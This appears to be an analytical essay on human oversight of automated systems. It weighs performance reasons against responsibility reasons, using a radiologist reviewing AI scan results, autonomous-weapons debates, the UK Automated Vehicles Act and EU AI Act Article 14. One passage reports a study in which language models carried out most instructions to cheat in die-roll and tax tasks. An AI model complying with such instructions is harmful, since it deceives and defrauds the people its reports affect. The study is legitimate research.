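Suppose a person gains a reward for a correct answer and incurs a penalty for a wrong one, and that she would be right 95 percent of the time and the machine 92 percent. If she counts her effort as a loss of 1 and the reward and penalty add up to 20, she accepts any machine that is at least 90 percent accurate, so she accepts this one although she would do better herself. If they add up to 50, she accepts only a machine that is at least 93 percent accurate, so she does the work herself. A person can therefore rely too much on a machine even without automation bias, because the extra accuracy isn't worth her effort.

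### Penalties for misses alone

A penalty for missed tumours also gives the radiologist a reason to override correct results. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 and she can send any patient for a further scan, at no cost to herself:

| What she does | Her effort per scan | Expected penalty per scan | Total cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skims | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Reviews carefully | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sends every patient for a further scan | 0 | 0 | 0 |

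The penalty is high enough that she does better by reviewing carefully than by skimming, but she does better still by sending everyone for another scan. Out of every 100,000 patients, 99,000 would have an unnecessary scan. Even if each referral meant half a unit of paperwork for her, she would still rather refer everyone than read the scans. A higher penalty would only strengthen that preference.

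The hospital could also penalise false overrides, but it would have to allow for how often each kind of mistake is discovered. Suppose a missed tumour is ten times as harmful as a needless scan, and the hospital sets its penalties in the same ratio. Misses are discovered half the time, but needless scans only a tenth of the time, because few patients complain about a scan that found nothing. The radiologist then faces expected penalties of fifty to one and will order too many scans. To make the expected penalties ten to one, the penalty for a miss should be only twice the penalty for a needless scan.

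Sometimes an operator faces blame whatever she does. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of social workers who use predictive software in child welfare. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. When blame is equally likely either way, it doesn't help the social worker decide which cases to override.

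### When a penalty cannot work

Penalties also stop working when the operator cannot pay them. Suppose the radiologist has savings of 3,000 and no insurance. If the software errs in 1 percent of cases, the penalty only has to exceed 500 to make her careful, and she can pay that. If it errs in 0.1 percent of cases, the penalty has to exceed 5,000. A court could order her to pay 10,000, but she would lose only 3,000, which is not enough to make her careful. As the software becomes more accurate, the necessary penalty is more likely to exceed what any individual could pay.

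A hospital could threaten the radiologist's career instead, or pay the damages itself. If it pays, the victim receives compensation, but the radiologist has less to lose, so the hospital must watch how she works. Its insurer may have a similar reason to watch the hospital. Htin points out that an insurer can charge a lower premium to a firm that adopts a safety measure, which gives the firm a reason to adopt it even if no individual could pay for the harm.

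If the operator cannot affect the result, *d* in the formula is zero and no penalty is high enough to help. A radiologist with five seconds per scan might respond to a penalty by asking for higher pay to cover the risk, or by leaving for another hospital, but she would not catch more tumours. Htin calls an operator in this position a "liability sponge", a term close in meaning to "moral crumple zone". Penalising the radiologist can reduce safety if it lets the hospital avoid paying for the time or equipment that would have prevented the harm.

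The incentive argument therefore depends entirely on performance. If holding the radiologist liable didn't reduce harm, the argument would give no reason to do it. It may also support holding someone else liable, such as a manufacturer who could prevent the same errors more cheaply.

### The Learned Hand test

Even legal fault can depend on a calculation of expected harm. Under the common law, a person is negligent if she fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. To decide what is reasonable, American courts sometimes use a test named after the judge Learned Hand. Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if:

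*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss.

Hand stated the test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board, which is a question about human control. Hand answered it by comparing the cost of having a person there with the harm that person might prevent.

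In the hospital, *P* should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. The burden of careful review, *B*, is 1, and review prevents an uncorrected error in 0.4 percent of cases, so skimming is negligent if a missed tumour causes a loss greater than 250. When the software's error rate falls to 0.1 percent, careful review prevents an uncorrected error in only 0.04 percent of cases, and the loss must exceed 2,500. If each missed tumour causes a loss of 1,000, skimming is therefore negligent at the original error rate but not at the lower one. *B* should also include the harm from any extra false overrides that careful review would cause.

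The law would require care when the loss is above 250, but the radiologist has a selfish reason to take care only when the penalty is above 500, because only half of all misses are discovered. If she had to pay exactly the loss she caused, she would skim whenever the loss was between 250 and 500. A penalty of twice the loss would correct this.

A court could also strengthen her incentive to review carefully by penalising her only for misses that follow a careless review. Careful review would then protect her from the penalty instead of only making it less likely, so a penalty above 250 would be enough. But the law usually makes a careless person pay only for harm that care would have prevented, and under that rule the penalty would again have to exceed 500.

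The test is hard to apply when the software finds patterns that no doctor can see. Htin argues that *B* then "approaches infinity", since the radiologist cannot check the result. Under the test she would not be at fault, but a court that knows the patient died may still conclude that she should have noticed something. Htin worries that when courts judge in hindsight like this, people have little idea beforehand of what the law requires.

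A patient who says that the radiologist was at fault may therefore mean only that it would have been worth the cost for the radiologist to take more care. Fault in that sense adds nothing to the performance-related reasons, but other theories of negligence do add something. Htin mentions corrective justice, which holds that people who wrong someone owe it to that person to repair the harm, whether or not making them do so prevents future accidents.

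### Do accountable people take more care?

Experiments give some support to the incentive argument, although most made people explain themselves rather than fining them. They also show how much room for improvement there can be. Skitka's *Automation* describes a simulated flight task in which 80 students responded to gauges and to points on a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when something needed their attention. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges never did.

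When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who relied on it missed an average of 2.44 events out of six, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six. The students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89% compared with 84%, because the aid was usually right.

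In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants in a similar task that they would have to justify how they performed. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. It therefore matters what people have to answer for. If a hospital asked the radiologist to account only for how many scans she read, it would have no reason to expect her to read them more accurately.

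The result may not apply to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that imposing accountability did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. Perhaps professionals' sense of duty is formed before they enter an experiment, and the experimenter can add little to it. Careful pilots may also be more likely to say that they feel accountable.

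Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier studies of accountability and automation, including the one by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. He notes that in past accountability research, a researcher was present as an authority figure. In his own experiment, 40 people shared resources with an automated partner in a computer game, and half of them expected an interview afterwards. Expecting an interview changed how much people shared and the separate scores of the player and the partner, but did not significantly change their combined score.

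Wilkins cites a review of research on accountability between people, which found that accountability helped most when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, and did not know what their audience thought. A radiologist who knows that her head of department dislikes overrides might try to please him instead of thinking harder about the scan.

Holstein and colleagues tested three payment schemes by asking 180 people to classify 30 distorted images. For each image, participants could accept an AI's answer or find their own. One group earned a fixed amount for each correct answer. A second group earned less per correct answer but received a bonus for each one they found themselves. A third group could earn a larger bonus, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low. Maximum earnings were the same for all three groups.

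The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved the combined performance of the person and the AI. The bonus that applied to every image led some people to pursue it at the expense of accuracy. These were small payments for an easy task, so the results don't show how a doctor would respond to a threat to her licence. But they support the hospital example's conclusion that a badly designed incentive can make people work harder at the wrong thing.

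### Delegating to avoid blame

Holding the operator responsible can give her employer a reason to misuse her. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied this by having groups of four students divide 20 points. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair split that gave him and the second player 9 each and the other two 1 each. He could instead let the second player choose. One of the two players who stood to lose from the unfair split could then spend a point to take up to 7 points from the others.

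When the first player chose the unfair split himself, the players who could punish him took an average of 4.27 points from him. When he delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, they took only 1.31 points from the first player and 3.96 from the second. Delegation became the first player's most profitable choice. He delegated 17 percent of the time when nobody could punish him and 56 percent when somebody could.

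In another version, the first player could delegate to a computerised die that had a 40 percent chance of choosing the unfair split. When it did, he lost an average of 2.98 points to punishment, compared with 4.64 when he chose the unfair split himself. Delegating to a person reduced his punishment much more. This suggests that a manager who wants to escape blame would gain more from putting a person between himself and the result than from using a machine alone. A die has no skill, however, so people might be more forgiving of someone who relied on good software.

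Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern by how much each player's choice raised the chance of the unfair split. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based only on the outcome or on how unkind each player's intentions were. Awkwardly, it implies that a hospital that replaced its radiologists with more accurate software would bear no responsibility for the tumours the software still missed, because doing so lowered the chance of a missed tumour. The software could not bear responsibility for them either.

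A person can be blamed without having had any real choice. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* reports experimental evidence that people can avoid blame by delegating to intermediaries who have no power over the result. These intermediaries are a small-scale example of a moral crumple zone. A hospital that can shift blame to a radiologist who has five seconds per scan has less reason to give her more time.

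Delegation can also change how people behave when nobody threatens to punish them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people were paid according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75 percent were honest when they had to give a machine an explicit rule for what to report, and about half were when they chose example data for it to learn from. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent were honest.

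Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions made cheating easier because people did not have to tell the machine to lie. If so, a sense of responsibility affects behaviour, and that sense weakens when people don't have to say exactly what they want. A hospital manager who tells a supplier to "reduce unnecessary referrals" may feel less responsible for missed tumours than one who has to write down how many missed tumours he will accept.

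Delegating to machines did not always lead to worse behavior than delegating to people. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines for no more cheating than they asked of human agents in the die-roll task, and for only slightly more in a tax-paying task. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating to machines made people more cooperative in a game where a group had to act together to avoid a loss. How people give instructions and what they stand to gain may matter more than whether they delegate to a machine.

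The human and AI agents differed more. In Köbis and colleagues' two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the die-roll task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting after the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most. The newest of these models date from 2024, so the rates may no longer hold.

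These findings give a reason to have a person carry out some instructions, because she may refuse a bad one. But this reason is again instrumental, since if a machine refused the same instructions as an honest employee, having the employee do the work would prevent no additional harm.

### Someone to answer for the harm

Suppose the software misses a tumour and the patient dies. The hospital pays his family, corrects the software and shows that its error rate is the lowest in the country. The family may still want someone to explain why he died, admit that it was wrong and accept blame if blame is due. They could want this even if it would not prevent any future deaths.

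The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem its usual name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because she can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that this becomes unfair when a machine learns from experience and changes its behaviour in ways nobody could predict. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

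Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He asked who would be to blame if such a weapon killed soldiers who had surrendered. He thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commander for a choice they did not control, and pointless to blame a machine that cannot suffer punishment. As Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises the argument, humanitarian law requires that someone can justly be held responsible for deaths in war, so armies should not use weapons that make this impossible. Sparrow also thought that basic respect, even for an enemy, requires someone to accept responsibility for killing him.

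Sparrow's argument would apply even to a weapon that killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, so it doesn't depend on performance. But it assumes that a commander who chooses an unpredictable weapon cannot fairly be held responsible for what it does. This is doubtful if he knew it was unpredictable, because he could have chosen another weapon. He may not have intended the particular killing, but he can still be blamed for taking the risk.

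The argument is also weaker outside war. Nobody is to blame when a careful radiologist misses a tumour that few doctors would have seen, yet hardly anyone concludes that doctors should stop reading scans. The patient's family can reasonably expect someone to explain what happened and blame anyone who deserves it. If nobody deserves blame, an honest explanation may be all that anyone owes them.

### Can a responsibility gap be acceptable?

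Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied to Sparrow in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that whether someone is to blame for each death is not the crucial question. Engineers build things to a standard of reliability, and some people may die even when a product meets it. Simpson and Müller argued that an autonomous weapon could be permissible if it exposed people to less risk, if it distributed the remaining risk fairly, and if public authorities set and enforced a proper standard.

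This reply is persuasive when automation makes everyone safer. If radiologists miss 50 tumours in a set of scans and the software misses 20, a hospital that kept the radiologists only so that someone could take the blame would leave 30 more patients with undetected tumours.

The change may be unfair even though the total is lower. Suppose the radiologists missed 25 tumours in men and 25 in women, while the software misses none in men and 30 in women. Fewer people are harmed overall, but women are worse off than before. They could reasonably ask the hospital to justify the change, and the average error rate would not justify it. Simpson and Müller's argument therefore allows for more than a comparison of total harm, and under it someone is still responsible for the standard.

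John Danaher argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option does serious moral harm. For example, a doctor with one intensive-care bed and two dying patients may choose as well as anyone could and still feel guilty for years. He argued that people can deal with such choices by pretending they are not tragic, by making someone take responsibility for them or by delegating them. In his view, each approach has drawbacks, but delegating to a machine is sometimes the best option because it spares people a heavy burden.

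Danaher's argument does not extend to ordinary mistakes. Missing a visible tumour is not a tragic choice, and sparing the radiologist the guilt would benefit her but harm her patients. Even in the single-bed case, whoever writes the machine's rules has to decide what should count in favour of each patient, and so takes on some of the burden. Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment gives another reason for caution. The players who delegated most often did not face a tragic choice, since they could have divided the points fairly. Delegation let many of them profit from an unfair split while someone else took most of the punishment.

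Other philosophers deny that machines create responsibility gaps. Veluwenkamp counts Sebastian Köhler and colleagues, Daniel Tigard, and Simpson and Müller among them. One argument for this position is that there is no gap whether or not someone could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the harm. If someone could have, she is responsible for failing to do so. If nobody could have, the harm was an accident that calls for no blame. This would explain how Simpson and Müller can accept blameless deaths but deny that there is a gap, since they may think that a death within a fair standard of safety calls for no blame.

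The dilemma works well for a single decision-maker but less well for a large organisation. Suppose 20 people each make a small, reasonable simplification in the software, and only the combination causes it to miss tumours. No single person could have foreseen the result, but the organisation could have tested for it. It seems wrong to call the deaths an accident or to blame any one of the 20. Someone who denies there is a gap would have to hold responsible either the organisation itself or a manager whose job included arranging such tests. If the organisation had never given anyone that job, the people who ran it could be held responsible for that failure.

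Veluwenkamp points out that even if someone is always responsible, it may be the wrong person, so it still matters who has the control that responsibility requires. For example, if a radiologist who never saw a patient's scan apologizes to the family, they have someone to blame, but the radiologist can't explain to them what went wrong.

The need for someone to answer for harm is therefore a reason, separate from performance, to have a person who can explain the decisions behind a system and accept justified criticism of them. But in most of these cases, that person does not have to be the operator. The reason is also weaker than Sparrow thought, because people can sometimes accept a harm for which nobody is to blame.

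### Better judgement or a person's judgement

McCoy and colleagues call moral reasons for human control the most "technologically intractable", meaning that better technology is least likely to remove them. In support, they say that people are better than machines at applying vague rules with sensitivity to context and human values, and have a greater capacity for empathy. They also say that people give human decisions a moral weight that they don't give to a machine's.

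The claim about moral weight is the only one that better technology could not weaken. A just verdict depends partly on understanding the defendant's circumstances, but a machine could in principle come to understand them as well as a judge does.

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser separate two similar arguments about autonomous weapons. Their first argument is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes go wrong where a good person would not. This is a prediction about results, and it is less convincing for a machine that learns from examples of human judgement, though such a machine may still learn the wrong lesson from them.

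Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument would apply even if the machine made no mistakes. They describe a racist soldier who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets, but his actions still seem wrong because he acts for the wrong reasons. They argue that a machine also fails to act for the right reasons, since it does not act for reasons at all.

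Veluwenkamp uses the distinction between normative and motivating reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, such as a defendant having acted in self-defence. A motivating reason is the belief and desire that lead someone to act. A good judge acquits the defendant because she recognises that he acted in self-defence and wants to do justice. A machine could acquit whenever the same fact was present, and so match the normative reasons perfectly, without having any motivating reasons.

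### A machine that always agrees with a good judge

Suppose a machine always reaches the verdict a good judge would reach, including in cases nobody expected. A court would then not need the judge for her empathy, wisdom or feeling for context, since she would use them only to reach the same verdict. Any remaining reason to have a human judge must concern the fact that a person decides.

There are stronger reasons to want a person to be responsible than a machine's lack of motives. The machine is less like the racist soldier, whose motives are bad, than like a judge who feels nothing for the people before her and applies the law correctly out of habit. She may not be admirable, but few people would overturn her sentences for that. Most people also accept a fine from an automatic speed camera, which does not care about road safety.

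A criminal sentence expresses the community's condemnation of what the offender did, which a speeding fine hardly does. A machine can print the words, but it has no standing in the community and cannot condemn anyone. A victim may also want another person to recognise that the offender wronged her. These are reasons for a judge to take personal responsibility for the verdict, even if a machine suggested it.

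A judge can make a machine's verdict her own only if she is free to reject it. But if the machine is always right, she would be wrong whenever she rejected its verdict. A court that keeps a judge so that a person is responsible must therefore accept that she may make some results worse.

The argument from dignity is also weaker in this case. If the machine takes into account everything the defendant says and gives it the same weight as the judge would, it meets much of the demand that someone consider his circumstances. It does not meet the stronger demand that a fellow human decide out of respect for him, which is most plausible when he faces years in prison, because a judge can understand what it means to lose those years.

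Some moral theories exclude such reasons. According to many versions of consequentialism, the view that only the outcomes of actions matter morally, everyone ultimately has the same reason to act, which is to bring about the best result. Veluwenkamp calls reasons of this kind agent-neutral and contrasts them with agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting. A consequentialist of this kind has reason to prefer a human judge only if having a person decide leads to better results, such as less suffering or more trust in the courts. Someone who believes that judges have a special duty to decide for themselves will disagree, and measuring results could not settle that disagreement.

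No court could know that it had such a machine. It could compare the machine's verdicts with those of good judges in past cases, but agreement would not prove that the machine would handle a new kind of crime as they would. Good judges also sometimes come to see that an accepted practice is unjust, and a machine that had learned from older verdicts might keep repeating it. Courts therefore have good reason to keep human judges for their judgement, but this reason concerns performance, and it weakens as evidence about the machine improves.

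Responsibility is a reason for human control that does not weaken as automated systems improve, but it applies to fewer decisions than people often suppose. It is strongest for sentencing, which condemns a person and takes away his freedom. It is weaker for bail, where the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study had to consider only the risk of misconduct, although a defendant may still want a person to hear him before he loses his freedom. It barely applies to reading a scan, since whether a shadow is a tumour is not a moral question. The hospital does make a moral choice when it decides how many needless biopsies to accept for each cancer it finds, but a person can make that choice before the software reads any scans.

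## How do the two kinds of reason differ in what they require?

The performance reason requires a human to improve the system's results, but it doesn't matter who she is. The responsibility reason requires an identifiable person with real power over the system and enough knowledge of it, though she may have used that power long before the system ran. A hospital that wants both accurate diagnoses and a person responsible for them may therefore have to make several choices differently from one that wants only accuracy.

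| Choice | To improve performance | To secure responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| When she acts | While someone can still correct the result | Whenever she can shape what the system does, including before it runs |
| Who she is | Anyone whose errors differ from the machine's | A particular person whom those affected can identify |
| How many people | As many as prevent more harm than they cost | Few enough that each has a clear task |
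| What she must know | Signs that this output is wrong | What the system can do, how it fails, and that she must answer for it |
| Time | Enough to examine the case or recover from a failure | Enough to make a real decision, about a case or about the system's limits |
| Authority | To change outputs | To change, limit or refuse to use the system |
| Evidence | A comparison of results with and without her | Records of what she knew and decided, and tests of whether she could have changed the result |
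| As the machine improves | The reason weakens and may reverse | The reason remains, though harm becomes rarer |

A hospital can have good evidence for one kind of reason and none for the other. A trial might show that outside readers halved the software's errors, but a patient couldn't find out who had read his scan. A job description might name the radiologist who answers for every diagnosis, but it wouldn't show that she had time to look at the scans.

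The two reasons also require different knowledge. To spot a faint tumour, the person reading a scan needs to know about that particular scan. The head of radiology needs to know how often the software fails, and on which patients, if she is to answer for using it. She could know this without being able to read a scan herself.

### Two reviewers and one missed tumour

The two kinds of reason can conflict over the number of reviewers. Suppose the software gets 1,000 of 100,000 scans wrong and a careful radiologist misses 40 percent of those errors. One reviewer leaves 400 errors. Two independent reviewers miss 40 percent of 40 percent, or 16 percent, and leave 160. (This ignores false overrides, which a second reviewer would also add to.)

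When two reviewers both miss a tumour on a scan, the first can say that her colleague was there to catch it, and the second can say that the scan had already been reviewed. Neither excuse is sound, because each reviewer could have prevented the mistake alone. But the patient may find it harder to get an answer, and each reviewer has less reason to take care.

In the earlier example, a radiologist working alone took care only if the penalty for a traced miss was above 500. With a colleague, her care matters only for the errors the colleague misses. For her to take care, the penalty must now exceed 625 (500 ÷ 0.8) if the colleague skims and misses 80 percent of errors, or 1,250 (500 ÷ 0.4) if the colleague is careful and misses 40 percent.

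| Penalty for each reviewer | Errors left by one reviewer | What two reviewers do | Errors left by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | Both skim | 640 |
| 1,000 | 400 | One is careful and one skims | 320 |
| 1,500 | 400 | Both are careful | 160 |

With a penalty of 600, adding a second reviewer raises the number of errors from 400 to 640, even though the two reviewers work independently and are as skilled as before.

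The hospital can avoid this by recording each reading separately and judging each radiologist on her own misses, including those her colleague caught. A careful colleague then exposes 60 percent of her misses immediately. If the hospital still traces half of the rest later, 80 percent are found in total. The penalty needed to keep her careful falls to about 313, less than when she worked alone. She would sometimes face a penalty for a mistake that harmed nobody. A court would be unlikely to award damages for such a mistake, but an employer could take it into account.

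### Four arrangements

The hospital could satisfy either kind of reason, both or neither. Suppose it sends the 5,000 scans that the software marks as doubtful to a pool of anonymous outside readers. If they are as good as the radiologist in the earlier example, they reduce total errors from 1,000 to 623. But no reader can be held responsible for an error, because nobody knows who read which scan.

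Suppose the head of radiology decides which scans the software may read and how much evidence it needs before it reports a tumour. She publishes these limits under her own name and never looks at a scan. She doesn't correct errors while the software runs, though well-chosen limits may prevent some. A patient whose tumour the software missed can ask her why she trusted it with scans like his.

A radiologist who reviews the doubtful scans under her own name could both improve the results and take responsibility for them. She would need the patient's history, enough time, the power to overrule the software and an accurate picture of its weaknesses. This arrangement is the most demanding, and it serves both purposes only as long as she prevents more harm than she causes.

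In the last arrangement, a radiologist signs every result after five seconds. She catches almost no errors and cannot fairly take the blame. Spending five seconds on each of 100,000 scans also takes 500,000 seconds, which is enough time to spend 100 seconds on each of the 5,000 doubtful scans.

The hospital could also combine the first two arrangements, with anonymous readers to catch errors and a named head of radiology to answer for the limits, because different people can satisfy the two kinds of reason. The patient would learn why the hospital used the software and the readers, but not why a reader had passed his scan. The hospital could easily fix that by recording who read it.

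### Does responsibility require an operator?

Responsibility does not require an operator if the head of radiology can answer for software that runs without her. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends this view for weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch, arguing that people can keep both control and responsibility by setting limits beforehand.

Wood starts from weapons that people already accept. Soldiers cannot steer an artillery shell once they have fired it, but they control the gun and answer for what they shell. Systems that shoot down incoming missiles often run with no human in or on the loop. A rule that required direct human control over each individual attack would forbid those systems too, so Wood regards it as, in effect, a ban on autonomous weapons.

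He argues that what matters is who sets the rules the weapon follows. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. His main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground but cannot tell them from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night when farmers are at home. They can also give it a short range, make it switch itself off after an hour, and require matching readings from several sensors before it fires.

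Each limit rules out some things the weapon might do, so its behaviour comes closer to what its users intend. If it still hits a bulldozer, its users are responsible because they knew this could happen and chose to take the risk.

The argument holds only if the users understand the weapon's weaknesses well enough to foresee what it will do, and are trying to obey the law. The weapon must also not keep learning in the field, because the users would then lose control over the program it follows.

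Wood calls a machine "will-extending" if it carries out what its user has decided, and "will-offloading" if the user lets it decide instead. Software that recommends targets can be will-offloading even when a soldier approves every strike. By the same reasoning, a head of radiology who sets careful limits has more control than a radiologist who signs each result in five seconds.

Limits set in advance cannot respond to facts that change afterwards. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to civilian use by the time of the strike. A soldier may also surrender after the launch. Cases like these are a good reason to accept McCoy and colleagues' view that meaningful human control has to go beyond "merely setting initial parameters".

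Wood replies that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, and that nobody fully controls an outcome. He accepts that users need to take more precautions as the time and distance between launch and strike grow. How much such changes matter depends on the length of the delay. If a possible target's status changes once every 100 hours on average, the chance of a change is about 0.01 percent during a shell's 36-second flight and nearly 10 percent during a weapon's ten-hour search.

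The kind of target also matters. Unlike a bus, a tank cannot become a civilian object overnight, so the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not risk hitting people who are wounded or surrendering. Wood's argument is convincing for short missions against tanks but much weaker for long missions against people.

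Even in the weaker cases, the objection does not show that nobody is responsible. A commander who sends such a weapon out against people for ten hours can be blamed for doing so. Wood says that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of his gun and is grossly negligent in using it. Control in this sense is enough for blame, but it doesn't make the use of the weapon acceptable. Someone who could call the weapon off when a soldier surrendered would prevent a wrongful death, and that is a performance-related reason to have her there.

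### Strict liability and insurance

If responsibility meant only that someone pays for the harm, the hospital would need neither an operator nor a named official. Under strict liability, a person or company must pay for certain harms even after taking reasonable care. Suppose the software's misses cost patients 100,000 units a year, and an improvement costing 30,000 would halve them. A manufacturer that has to pay for every miss would save 50,000 in compensation by making the improvement. One that pays only when a patient proves carelessness might save much less, because patients may be unable to find out why the software failed.

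Insurance ensures that there is money to pay the victim even when the operator could never afford the damages. But it can weaken the motive to prevent harm. If 100 hospitals share the cost of all their misses equally, a hospital that prevents 50,000 units of harm saves only 500 itself. To restore the motive, an insurer must charge each hospital according to its own record.

Strict liability can also discourage the use of safer machines if it applies only to machines. Suppose a hospital's radiologists would miss 50 tumours, ten of them through carelessness, and the software would miss 20. If the hospital pays for every machine miss but only for careless human misses, it would pay for 20 tumours with the software and ten with the radiologists, even though the software would miss 30 fewer tumours. Applying the same rule to both would remove this distortion.

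Strict liability and insurance can therefore replace an operator whose only purpose was to compensate victims or give someone a motive to take care, but not a person who explains what happened. An insurer can pay a patient's family without anyone having worked out why the patient died.

### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes responsibility for driving away from the person in the driver's seat. It lets the government authorise a car as self-driving only if the car can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or the road in order to intervene. The safety principles behind this performance standard must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

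Under the Act, a company called the "authorised self-driving entity" answers to the regulator for how the car drives. While the car is driving itself, prosecutors generally cannot charge the person in the driver's seat, the "user-in-charge", with offences arising from how it drives, though she keeps other duties, such as having insurance. If a law like this had covered the Uber car in Tempe and the authorities had approved it as self-driving, the woman at the wheel would have had no duty to watch the road, and the company would have had to answer for the software's failure to recognise Elaine Herzberg.

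The user-in-charge must still take over if the car signals her to, and she loses her protection once the time allowed for this has passed. The Act requires the car to give her enough warning and to cope safely if she does not respond. Much depends on how regulators apply these requirements, since some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed more than 20 seconds to take over. If the period were too short, she could again be blamed for a crash she had no real chance to prevent.

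The Act also requires the company to nominate an individual to be responsible for the safety information it provides, and she may be guilty of a crime if that information is false or misleading. Under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. No one has to prove fault first, and the insurer can then recover the money from whoever was liable.

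Most of this system is not yet operating. The Act became law in May 2024. In June 2025 the government said it would pilot taxi- and bus-like services from spring 2026, then implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight mainly for reasons of performance. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Manufacturers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system.

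An overseer with these abilities would also come close to meeting the control and knowledge conditions for responsibility. But Article 14 does not settle who answers for a decision, though other articles address part of that question. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation must give that explanation, but it need not make the overseer available.

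Article 14 also covers systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If one person misses an error, the other may catch it. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify both people, which makes it harder for each to blame the other.

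Article 14 does not require anyone to compare results with and without the overseer. A company could comply by training its staff well and giving them a stop button, and still not know whether the staff were correcting errors or adding them. The rule also has no practical effect yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that its safety laws already regulate.

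### Human judgement in the UN talks on weapons

Governments have tried to write both kinds of reason into rules for autonomous weapons. A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has met under a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), dealt with the two kinds of reason in separate parts.

One part of the draft said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed so that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. If obeying the law is part of the weapon's task, this is a performance-related reason. The proposed measures included limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and a ban on the weapon significantly changing its mission without human intervention.

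The other part concerned responsibility, which the draft said people cannot transfer to machines. States would have to ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of command, and should train personnel and give them displays they can understand.

Neither part required a person to approve each attack. Most of the measures are the kind of limits Wood describes. A weapon that nobody could recall might still comply if it destroyed or deactivated itself in time.

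The experts adopted a final report in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report kept the requirement for human control and judgement but removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, after certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes. These cuts affect both kinds of reason, because a commander cannot set sensible limits for a weapon whose behaviour she cannot predict, and investigators need to trace what the weapon did before they can blame anyone.

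The cuts left some demands for knowledge in place. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said that the report still requires people to be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. But states read the report's main requirement differently. Russia told the same meeting that each state should decide what form control takes. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the report should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

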